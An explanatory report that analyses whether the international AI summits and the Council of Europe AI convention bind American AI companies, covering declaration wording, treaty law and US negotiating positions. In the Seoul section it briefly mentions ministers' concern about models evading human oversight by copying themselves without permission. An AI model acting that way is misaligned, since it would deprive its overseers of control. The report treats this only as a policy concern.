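# Whether an AI safety summit will produce binding international obligations for American industry

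## What the AI summits have produced so far

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and civil society groups discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Each of the four meetings so far ended with a summit declaration, a statement that governments endorse but that normally has no legal force. None produced a treaty, meaning a written agreement between states that is governed by international law.

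Many frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. To bind them, a summit would normally have to lead to a binding obligation on the United States, meaning a duty under international law that a state is legally responsible for breaching. The United States would then have to impose that duty on its companies.

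### How the series works

The summit series has no charter, secretariat, member countries or mandate to negotiate a treaty. Countries volunteer to host. In *AI Summit 2027* (2026), a Federal Council press release of 28 January, the Swiss government confirmed that it wanted to host the next summit and left the final decision to the Delhi summit. Three weeks later, President Guy Parmelin announced in Delhi that Geneva would host, as Digital Watch reported in *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The host sets the theme, sends the invitations and bears the cost. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss government put its environment and transport ministry in charge of preparations and estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It also promised that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda or the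 political outcomes.

Attendance depends on what the host wants from the event. Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people representing 30 countries, while France brought more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to Paris, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Company heads also attend, and sometimes meet with the leaders. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) describes a closed final session at Bletchley between the chief executives of AI laboratories and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris and other leaders.

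The host also manages the drafting, mostly before the summit begins. Singh and Verdier, who co-chaired the working group for Paris, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to map the existing fields and needs of AI governance. A draft that the EU's Council secretariat sent to delegations on 7 February 2025, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), mentioned this work. Four days later that sentence had been removed, and the signatories instead took note of discussions in other international forums.

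India's text changed even less at the end. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February 2026, differs from the published declaration in little more than spelling and punctuation. It lists only the placeholders A, B and C under "Endorsing countries", so the remaining work was to collect signatories. When the text was already a day late, Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) quoted India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying that it had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped to pass 80.

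Governments do not vote on or ratify the summit declarations. A government that dislikes a sentence can ask the host to soften it or decline to endorse the declaration, and it can add its name months later. The declarations also leave out military AI. A footnote to the Paris statement limits the statement to civil uses and describes this as the practice of earlier summits.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

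Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the first declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories resolved to identify the risks together and build "risk-based policies across our countries". Their language on companies was milder, saying that frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and that governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans.

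Accounts at the time made the Bletchley declaration sound firmer than it was. The British *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it a landmark agreement, and Cuéllar wrote that 28 governments and leading companies had jointly committed to testing advanced models for safety before release. The declaration contains no such commitment. The summit's work on testing is in a separate chair's statement from the leaders' session.

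The Biden administration had little reason to hesitate over the Bletchley declaration. Days earlier, as Cuéllar noted, the White House had issued an executive order requiring certain companies to tell the government about training runs and test results for models that could threaten national security. That order was domestic law and went further than the declaration.

The Seoul summit produced two main texts, both reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024). In the first, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and an international network to link them. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement. The United States, which had announced its own safety institute at the Bletchley summit, endorsed both texts,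 while China endorsed neither.

The ministers' statement is the most specific text governments have agreed to in the summit series. The ministers named capabilities that would worry them, such as a model helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight by copying itself without permission. They recognised that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage such risks within their own jurisdictions. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. Even this statement uses the verbs "recognize", "plan" and "aim". Companies made separate, voluntary promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the leaders only noted.

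### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement does not mention the thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the statement deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainability. Its concrete items were a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on work, and an observatory on AI's energy use. In its one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments launched there.

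Counts of the signatories differ. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. An early list from the French president's office, in *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), names Estonia twice and includes consumer groups, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. Every version includes China but not the United States or Britain.

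The US government never gave a formal reason for not signing the Paris declaration, and a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles found that it declined to explain itself clearly on the day. The nearest thing to an explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry, objected to ideological bias in AI, and complained about the compliance costs that EU law imposes on smaller companies. CSIS relayed a narrower account, that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account fits the text better, since the declaration doesn't regulate anyone. Britain had nearly the opposite complaint. Its spokesperson wanted more practical clarity on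 global governance and more on national security.

A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, though news reports conflicted on whether it had. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists it 89th among 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, and the news site Common Dreams inferred that the United States "apparently" would not be among the endorsers. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, reported that the United States had signed.

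Most of the lower totals in other reports are earlier counts. The Indian IT ministry counted 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The White House's account of the meeting, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), covers Kratsios's speech and a set of programmes for selling American AI abroad, but does not mention the declaration the United States endorsed. The reason for the endorsement therefore has to be inferred from the declaration's text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. Governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a collection of use cases and a playbook on workforce training, and they recognise the importance of "industry-led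 voluntary measures" for security. The text contained little for the administration to refuse. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, drew the same inference as a criticism, telling AFP that American support showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". The think tank Brookings found the endorsement noteworthy, given the refusal in Paris and the administration's broad criticism of multilateral bodies.

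The administration turned down the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi one, which suited it better. Neither text would have bound the United States to anything, so the change does not show that the administration is moving towards accepting obligations.

Side by side, the four outcomes look like this:

| Summit | Endorsers | Main promises | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Identify frontier risks jointly; build risk-based national policies; support a research network | Endorsed; the text asked for less than Biden's own executive order |
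| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Link AI safety institutes; work on thresholds for severe risk | Endorsed both; it already had plans for a safety institute |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Public-interest AI platform; observatories on jobs and energy | Refused; no formal reason, though Vance attacked excessive regulation |
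| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Voluntary charters, platforms and guidance on access, skills, science, security and energy | Endorsed; no reason in the White House account |

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of endorsers roughly tripled and the focus shifted away from safety. Bletchley was called an AI Safety Summit, Paris an Action Summit and New Delhi an Impact Summit, and the texts changed too. Governments at Bletchley wrote at length about frontier models and catastrophic harm, while the New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

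Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, credited Vance with trying to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" in Paris. The French hosts already favoured that direction and had chosen their theme long before he spoke. Hosts want investment and high attendance, and a programme about growth makes both easier to get. TIME judged that the Indian summit, like the French one, was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. It also found that China was nearly absent from the Indian summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. China is nevertheless on the list of endorsers.

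After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and a return to existing commitments at the UN and elsewhere.

### Geneva and the UN track

The summits continued, and the next host, Switzerland, has again given safety a modest place. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for the meeting on 21 and 22 June 2027: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. Preparatory events called Road to Geneva will involve governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

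The Swiss Federal Council is aiming for "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the 2027 Geneva summit, but a treaty is not among its stated aims. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti has also spoken of giving the international dialogue "stable and effective processes". If these came to include a standing secretariat or a fixed drafting procedure, they would remove one practical obstacle to negotiating a firmer agreement at a later summit, such as the one the United Arab Emirates is set to host in 2028. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, which gives leaders, including the American president, another occasion to discuss AI, although the G20 also works through declarations.

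The United Nations runs a separate process with far wider membership. In 2024, an advisory body set up by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended an international scientific panel on AI. Governments at the UN General Assembly then committed, in the Global Digital Compact, to starting both that panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel supplies evidence, and the Dialogue gives governments a forum for discussion. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) puts participation at more than 170 countries, nearly twice as many as endorsed the New Delhi text.

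On 23 November 2026, Al Jazeera reported, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His deadline falls about five months after the Geneva summit, which makes the summit an obvious place to test support for the idea. But the framework need not be a treaty, and Guterres cannot require states to negotiate one. They would have to agree to negotiate, settle on a text and then each consent to it. Smaller groups can move faster. That same month, six countries and ten companies agreed to the Paris Call, a set of voluntary safety promises, though the United States was not among them.

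### Four tests for any outcome

An outcome from any meeting binds American companies through international law only if it passes all four tests. Readers can usually check the first two by reading the document on the day it is published, but the last two may take years to resolve.

1. The text must be binding. Governments have to adopt wording that creates duties under international law. All four summit declarations fail at this point, so the later tests have never come into play for them.
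2. The text must cover private firms. Treaties place duties on states, so this one would have to oblige each state to regulate the companies under its control. An agreement limited to how governments themselves use AI would leave frontier developers alone.
3. The United States must consent. Signature usually signals only an intention to join. Binding consent comes either through a treaty in the narrower American sense, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, or through an executive agreement, which rests on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers.
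4. There must be implementing law. Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning that US courts can apply them without a further act of Congress. For the rest, a statute or regulation has to turn the country's duty into a duty on companies, unless one already on the books does the job.

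## How to tell whether a summit text is binding, and on whom

Lawyers start with the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. The standard definition of a treaty, in Article 2, is a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but American officials treat most of its rules as customary international law, which binds states through their settled practice.

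The difficult part of the definition is "governed by international law". The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, took the phrase to include a requirement that governments intend to create legal duties towards each other. If they intend only to make a political promise, the document is not a treaty, even if presidents endorse it. Lawyers infer the intention from the wording and the circumstances in which governments drew up the text.

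### Signs in the wording

The verbs are the easiest thing to check. In a treaty, the parties "shall" do something, or "agree" or "undertake" to do it. Drafters of political texts prefer "intend to", "aim to", "should" and "encourage". "Will" is a less reliable sign, because British government lawyers use it as the standard verb in non-binding documents, while American lawyers are warier of it. Even "shall" can require little, since a government that "shall consider" testing rules only has to consider them.

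The closing clauses of a text are better evidence of whether it is binding, since a political text doesn't need them. A treaty normally sets out how a government gives its consent, how many governments must consent before the treaty takes effect, how a party can withdraw and what happens in a dispute. It also names a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original and records who has joined. None of the four AI summit declarations has any of these clauses.

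### A binding document that looked like minutes

A text can lack most of these signs and still bind. Saudi Arabia had been mediating a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over islands, shoals and a sea boundary since 1976. In 1987 both rulers accepted by letter that the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, should decide the matter, but their officials could not agree on what to ask it. At a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990, the two foreign ministers and their Saudi colleague signed a short document headed "Minutes". The two sides reaffirmed their earlier agreements and gave Saudi mediation until May 1991. After that they could go to the Court with a question worded as Bahrain had proposed, which Qatar now accepted.

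Qatar filed its case in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the Minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was signing a legally binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have allowed him to, since a treaty about territory first needed a law.

In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice rejected, by 15 votes to 1, the claim by Bahrain's foreign minister that he had meant to sign only a political understanding. The judges found that the Minutes he signed did more than summarise a discussion, because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted. It made no difference that Qatar had waited six months to register the Minutes with the UN, or that it might have skipped steps in its own constitution. Bahrain had also insisted on changing "either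 of the two parties" to "the two parties", so that neither could go to the Court alone. The judges still found in 1995, by 10 votes to 5, that they had jurisdiction, according to the Court's *Summaries of Judgments*.

The ruling shows that an official who signs a summit's "outcome document" without reading it closely could create a binding obligation, but it does not turn every such document into a treaty. The Minutes dealt with one defined dispute, contained a date, and rested on letters that both sides accepted as binding. Even so, one judge who voted with the majority accepted only "less readily" that they were an agreement. In a 1978 case over the Aegean Sea, the Court had already held that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, but it found that the one at issue, from the Greek and Turkish prime ministers, did not commit the two countries to accept a case brought by one side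 alone. Judges look mainly at a text's actual terms, so a text made up of aspirations would not be binding, whoever had signed it.

### The US government's own criteria

American officials must apply a similar test because the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive branch to send Congress the international agreements it concludes without a Senate vote. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023), part of the US federal regulations, contains the State Department's criteria for deciding what counts as an international agreement.

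A text must meet four criteria to be a binding international agreement. First, the parties must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations, and they must intend to bind themselves under international law. Second, the undertaking must be significant. Third, the language must be specific and give an objective way to judge whether a party has performed. Fourth, there must be at least two parties, so a president's one-sided promise is not an agreement, though such promises can occasionally bind. Form is a fifth, weaker consideration. Missing signatures or final clauses may suggest that the parties did not intend to be bound, but a text's title never determines whether it is binding.

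The regulation cites the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as a text with political weight but no legal force. Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed this declaration on security and human rights. The regulation's example of vague language is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", and most summit language on AI is about as specific. But vague language can still be binding. The regulation also cites two very general articles of the UN Charter that bind because the governments that accepted them intended them to.

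The State Department's Legal Adviser, or one of a few senior colleagues, makes the decision. An international court could still reach a different one.

Until 2023 the duty to report covered only binding agreements. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) placed political commitments outside the reporting framework. Congress then changed the Act, and a State Department (2023) rule issued that October extended reporting to "qualifying non-binding instruments". A document qualifies if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. Among other things, they consider whether it would require changes to US law, affect state laws or alter the responsibilities of people in the United States. It also qualifies if the chair or the senior minority member of either congressional foreign affairs committee asks about it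 in writing. Documents that rest on military or intelligence authorities are exempt.

Summit declarations will usually be exempt from this rule. Under the eCFR text, officials in most cases do not submit the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials, or the regular products of forums such as the G20, if these become public within 30 days. The New Delhi declaration became public within days, but a committee chair could still ask officials to submit it.

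The State Department's reports to Congress give outsiders a good way to check whether the United States has bound itself. At least once a month, the department sends congressional leaders the texts of new international agreements and qualifying non-binding instruments, with the legal authority for each and a note of any new law or regulation needed to carry it out. It must also publish binding agreements within 120 days of their entry into force, unless an exemption such as classification applies. Whether a summit outcome is listed as an international agreement or a non-binding instrument shows whether the government's own lawyers consider it binding.

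### What a signature does

Some treaties provide that a state is bound once it signs. Most large ones also require ratification, which Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as the act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound.

Between signing and ratifying a treaty, a state has a limited duty under Article 18. It must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. If the United States signed a treaty that required safety tests for frontier models, it would not have to impose the tests before ratifying. But if the treaty capped the size of training runs, and the government sponsored an enormous run just before the cap took effect, other signatories might have a complaint under Article 18.

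A government can easily back out of a treaty it has signed. The Clinton administration signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000, and in May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations arising from the signature.

A treaty "enters into force" when enough countries have ratified it, but a country that has only signed it still has only the Article 18 duty.

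### Duties on states and duties on companies

If the United States ratified an AI treaty, OpenAI and Anthropic would not be parties, and no foreign government could take them to the International Court of Justice, where only states can appear. The treaty would affect them only through American law.

The 1997 OECD convention against bribing foreign officials requires each party to make such bribery a crime under its own law. An American company that pays a bribe abroad can be prosecuted under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a 1977 statute that Congress amended in 1998 to fit the convention. If Congress had left a gap in the statute, the United States would have been in breach of the convention, but a company using the gap would have broken no American law.

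Some treaty rules, however, bind companies without a further statute. Passengers can sue airlines in US courts under the Montreal Convention of 1999 because its rules on liability for accidents are self-executing. An AI treaty could contain a liability rule precise enough for a judge to apply in the same way. Rules on testing or reporting are harder to write this way because somebody has to receive the reports and punish companies that don't file them, which generally takes a statute.

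Under the US criteria, a company cannot be a party to an international agreement, even if it signs alongside governments. The ten companies that joined November's Paris Call therefore could not have made it a treaty by signing it.

### Three texts, phrase by phrase

The table applies the test to phrases from the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and from the outcome of the September 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

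| Text | Phrase | Effect as written | What a binding version would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "risk-based policies across our countries" | A common aim; each government chooses its own policies | "Each Party shall require", followed by a defined test and the models it covers |
| Bletchley | "particularly strong responsibility" | A moral judgement about frontier developers | A duty on each state to make developers liable in its own law |
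| Bletchley | "encourage" | A request to companies | "Shall require", with the information, recipient and deadline named |
| New Delhi | "We, the participants" | Identifies who attended | "The Parties", and a clause on how they consent |
| New Delhi | "take note of" | Acknowledges that a document exists | A duty to apply the document |
| New Delhi | "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles" | Rules out legal force for the guidelines | Specific duties in their place |
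| US and China | "exchange views on risks and benefits" | A plan to talk | A duty to disclose specified information |
| US and China | "establish a bilateral communication channel" | A fairly concrete promise, with no details | One agreed text, a definition of "incident" and a deadline for warnings |

At Bletchley, governments also recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, which leaves no standard for judging a breach. To make the declaration binding, negotiators could turn a single promise, such as testing before release, into a duty on each state to require the test from developers in its jurisdiction. They would then have to agree which models to cover. Ministers took up a similar question, about risk thresholds, in Seoul but had dropped it by the Paris summit.

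The New Delhi declaration would need more rewriting to become binding. Its opening words, reprinted by NewsX (2026), refer to "participants from countries and international organizations". The phrase "voluntary and non-binding" comes from the conclusion of the draft held by the Council of the EU, which the final text follows almost word for word. Read strictly, the phrase describes the guidelines that the summit was meant to promote. The declaration contains no sentence disclaiming its own legal force, but it hardly needed one, because even with every "voluntary" deleted, the text would contain no duty that a government could breach.

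The US-China outcome is a closer case. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same wording. Two states made a fairly concrete promise, using the same verb the foreign ministers used in the Doha Minutes.

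Most of the other evidence suggests that the text is not binding. The two governments issued separate statements, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Two related documents can form a treaty under Article 2, and diplomats often make agreements by exchanging notes, but these statements were summaries for the public. They were also not fully consistent. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

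The promise also has little content to enforce. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the fact sheet leaves "incident" undefined. It also quotes Kratsios, who wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". His remark is some evidence that the Americans did not intend a legal commitment. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked who would sit at each end of the line. The mechanism was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

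The channel is therefore very probably a political commitment. A signed exchange of notes with a definition, named contact points and a time limit for warnings would be enough to make it binding, but it would then oblige two governments to warn each other. It would affect American developers only if the US government also promised to collect incident reports from them and had a law that let it demand the reports.

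### Common misreadings

Headline writers tend to use words that suggest a treaty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, called the September outcome a "pact", and Stan called it a "deal". VOA used "accord" in its headline about a declaration on supply chains. Fortune (2026) described the New Delhi declaration as a "nonbinding agreement", which is correct in everyday English. In US legal usage, though, an "international agreement" is binding, and the word "nonbinding" is easily dropped when others repeat the story.

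Verbs such as "signed" and "adopted" do not show that a summit declaration is binding. NewsX reported in a headline that the United States, Russia and China had signed the New Delhi declaration, but the text lists them as endorsing it. Signing it would not have made it binding either, since governments signed the Helsinki Final Act and it is not legally binding. Governments cannot "ratify" a summit declaration, because ratification is a step in joining a treaty. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, uses "adopted", which is not a sign of legal force either. Even when governments adopt a treaty, they are only settling its final wording.

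Announcements of future agreements need the same care. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or how they would apply. US regulations allow spoken agreements, but these must be as specific as written ones, and officials must then put them in writing. The September list also promised to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". Whether that memorandum is binding will depend on its terms, since governments use the title for both binding and non-binding documents.

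Many treaties have no court or penalties behind them, but a state that breaks one is still legally responsible to the other parties. People are therefore mistaken when they dismiss a text because it lacks both.

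## The one AI treaty the United States has signed, and how it treats private companies

The only AI treaty the United States has signed is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated it between 2022 and 2024, outside the AI summits. Unlike the four summit declarations, it has the wording and closing clauses of a binding text. The Biden administration pushed during the talks to keep private companies out of the convention and got most of what it wanted. It signed the convention on 5 September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it.

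### From mandate to treaty

In May 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. An expert committee carried out the study and reported in December 2020. Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee weighed two kinds of treaty. An ordinary convention would impose concrete duties and give rights to individuals, while a framework convention would set out broad principles and let governments decide how to apply them. The experts thought that detailed rules might be premature and could obstruct innovation, and that states would join a framework convention more readily.

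A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022, with instructions to draft a framework convention that could include a binding instrument "of a transversal character". Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the talks as observers. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, delayed the work until it had a mandate in November 2022, so serious bargaining started only in spring 2023. The committee agreed the text in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May. The process took five years from the first request for a study, even with a permanent secretariat supporting it.

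### What the convention requires

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius mostly requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures. These must ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, that people can hold someone accountable for harm, and that transparency and oversight rules fit the risk. When an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the people affected must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions.

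Article 16 comes closest to the subject of the safety summits. It requires governments to have measures for identifying, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Governments must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the article contains nothing like the thresholds for dangerous capabilities that ministers discussed in Seoul.

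The word "maintain" gives governments a lot of discretion, because a country whose existing laws already meet the treaty's requirements doesn't have to pass new ones. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, governments can comply through guidance, case law and even non-binding measures. The report helps readers interpret the treaty but is not authoritative. It also states that the convention creates no new human rights and only applies existing ones to AI.

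Supervision is light. Each party must give an independent body the power to oversee compliance at home, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on, and any party can leave on three months' notice.

Article 3 then takes three areas out of the convention, wholly or in part:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, even when a company carries them out. Those activities must still comply with other international law.
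- **National defence.** The convention does not cover it at all.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not apply to systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption would matter most to frontier developers, since it covers much of what they do before a release. According to the explanatory report, if a system reaches users, its design and development should in principle also comply with the treaty, so for released models the exemption mainly delays scrutiny. Article 3 does not specify whether a model used only inside its developer's business counts as available for use.

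The EU insisted on leaving national security out of the treaty. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews and finds that American officials wanted it covered. They argued that if it were covered, governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had just fought to keep security uses out of the EU's own AI Act.

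### The dispute over private companies

The first drafts applied to AI activities whether "undertaken by public or private actors". They also gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review. Stoyanova found that both features were gone by the July 2023 draft.

The American delegation had said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. At a meeting in Strasbourg around early June 2023, it proposed letting each government opt in to wider coverage. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) quoted the proposal, under which any party "may" declare how far the convention would apply beyond its own design, development and use of AI. A government that made no declaration would have had no duties concerning private companies. Britain, Canada and Israel supported limiting the treaty to public bodies, and Japan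 later joined them.

The EU wanted an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government formally exempted them. A government determined to keep its companies out could have done so under either an opt-in or an opt-out, so the dispute was largely about the default and who would have to explain themselves. Euractiv pointed out that an opt-in would spare governments embarrassment. Hoxtell likewise concluded that the final solution let Washington sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

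The talks stalled at the plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024. The law firm Akin reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that the United States and its allies had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. Resolving the dispute before the next plenary, in mid-March, was left largely to the United States and the European Union.

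The United States had no vote in the committee, but it had influence because others valued its signature. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* said the treaty's reach would be diluted without it. Germany, France and several other EU countries told the Commission's negotiators that wide participation mattered more than strict wording. They could accept looser wording because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU whatever the convention said.

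American companies had little reason to lobby hard. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the businesses that took part, but Hoxtell found that business attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. By then companies expected the treaty to set high-level principles for governments and to create no new direct duties for businesses.

### Why the Americans held out

Most of the reasons Hoxtell's interviewees gave concerned domestic law. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, and the negotiators did not want to get ahead of it. Until Congress acted, the administration had only the powers that existing statutes gave it. Apart from its reporting rules for developers, President Biden's 2023 executive order applied mostly to federal agencies. Rules for government contractors were acceptable because Congress had already given the executive branch authority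 over them.

Federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, is not among these reasons. The convention addresses it separately in Article 33, which lets a federal country enter a reservation (a formal statement limiting what it accepts) where its constitution prevents the central government from requiring its states to act. The convention allows no other reservation. The federal government must still refer the relevant provisions to its states and encourage them to act. Federalism may have mattered more in private, but the committee's secretariat told Stoyanova that governments' positions are not public.

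The Biden administration took this position even though it favoured international work on AI safety. Its officials saw a binding convention on government use of AI as useful in the rivalry with China, but they refused to make the convention's rules apply to private companies by default. A future summit that proposed such a rule would therefore face an objection that predates President Trump. Without legislation from Congress, a change of president would not remove it.

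### The compromise in Article 3(1)(b)

The final text divides companies into two groups. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". Under Article 3(1)(b), each party "shall address risks and impacts" from all other companies' AI activities in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must also file a declaration of how it will do so, either by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to these companies or by "taking other appropriate measures".

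Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the opt-in. That is right about the practical result, although the text requires slightly more than the American proposal of 2023 did. No party may ignore private companies altogether, and each government must state its approach publicly. The explanatory report states that this duty is binding, but the same paragraph says that governments need not pass legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could plausibly comply by backing an industry code of conduct.

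Babická and Giacomin object in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that neither the treaty nor the report explains what "other appropriate measures" are. The report does give examples, including industry agreements that support self-regulation, but it sets no minimum, so there is little basis for saying that a government has broken the rule unless it does nothing.

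Three parties or signatories have filed declarations on private companies, and they chose differently:

| Declaration | Approach to private companies | What it means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, on signing, 5 September 2024 | Applies Chapters II to VI to private actors | Once Norway ratifies, its law would have to hold companies to the convention's principles, including those on remedies and risk management |
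| Ukraine, on signing, 15 May 2025 | Will take "other appropriate measures" | Unclear, because the declaration names no measure |
| EU, on ratifying, 15 May 2026 | Applies Chapters II to VI through the AI Act to companies that market, supply or use AI in the EU | Companies comply with a law that already exists |

Norway and Ukraine may end up differing little in practice, though their declarations seem opposed. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish between the two options because the explanatory report allows flexible measures in general terms. Norway could carry out its promise with modest changes, and Ukraine could pass a strict law and call it an appropriate measure. Governments can also amend their declarations at any time, so a country could extend the convention's rules to companies, or withdraw them, without reopening the treaty.

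The United States has filed no declaration. It did not have to when it signed, because a government may wait until it ratifies.

### Where ratification stands

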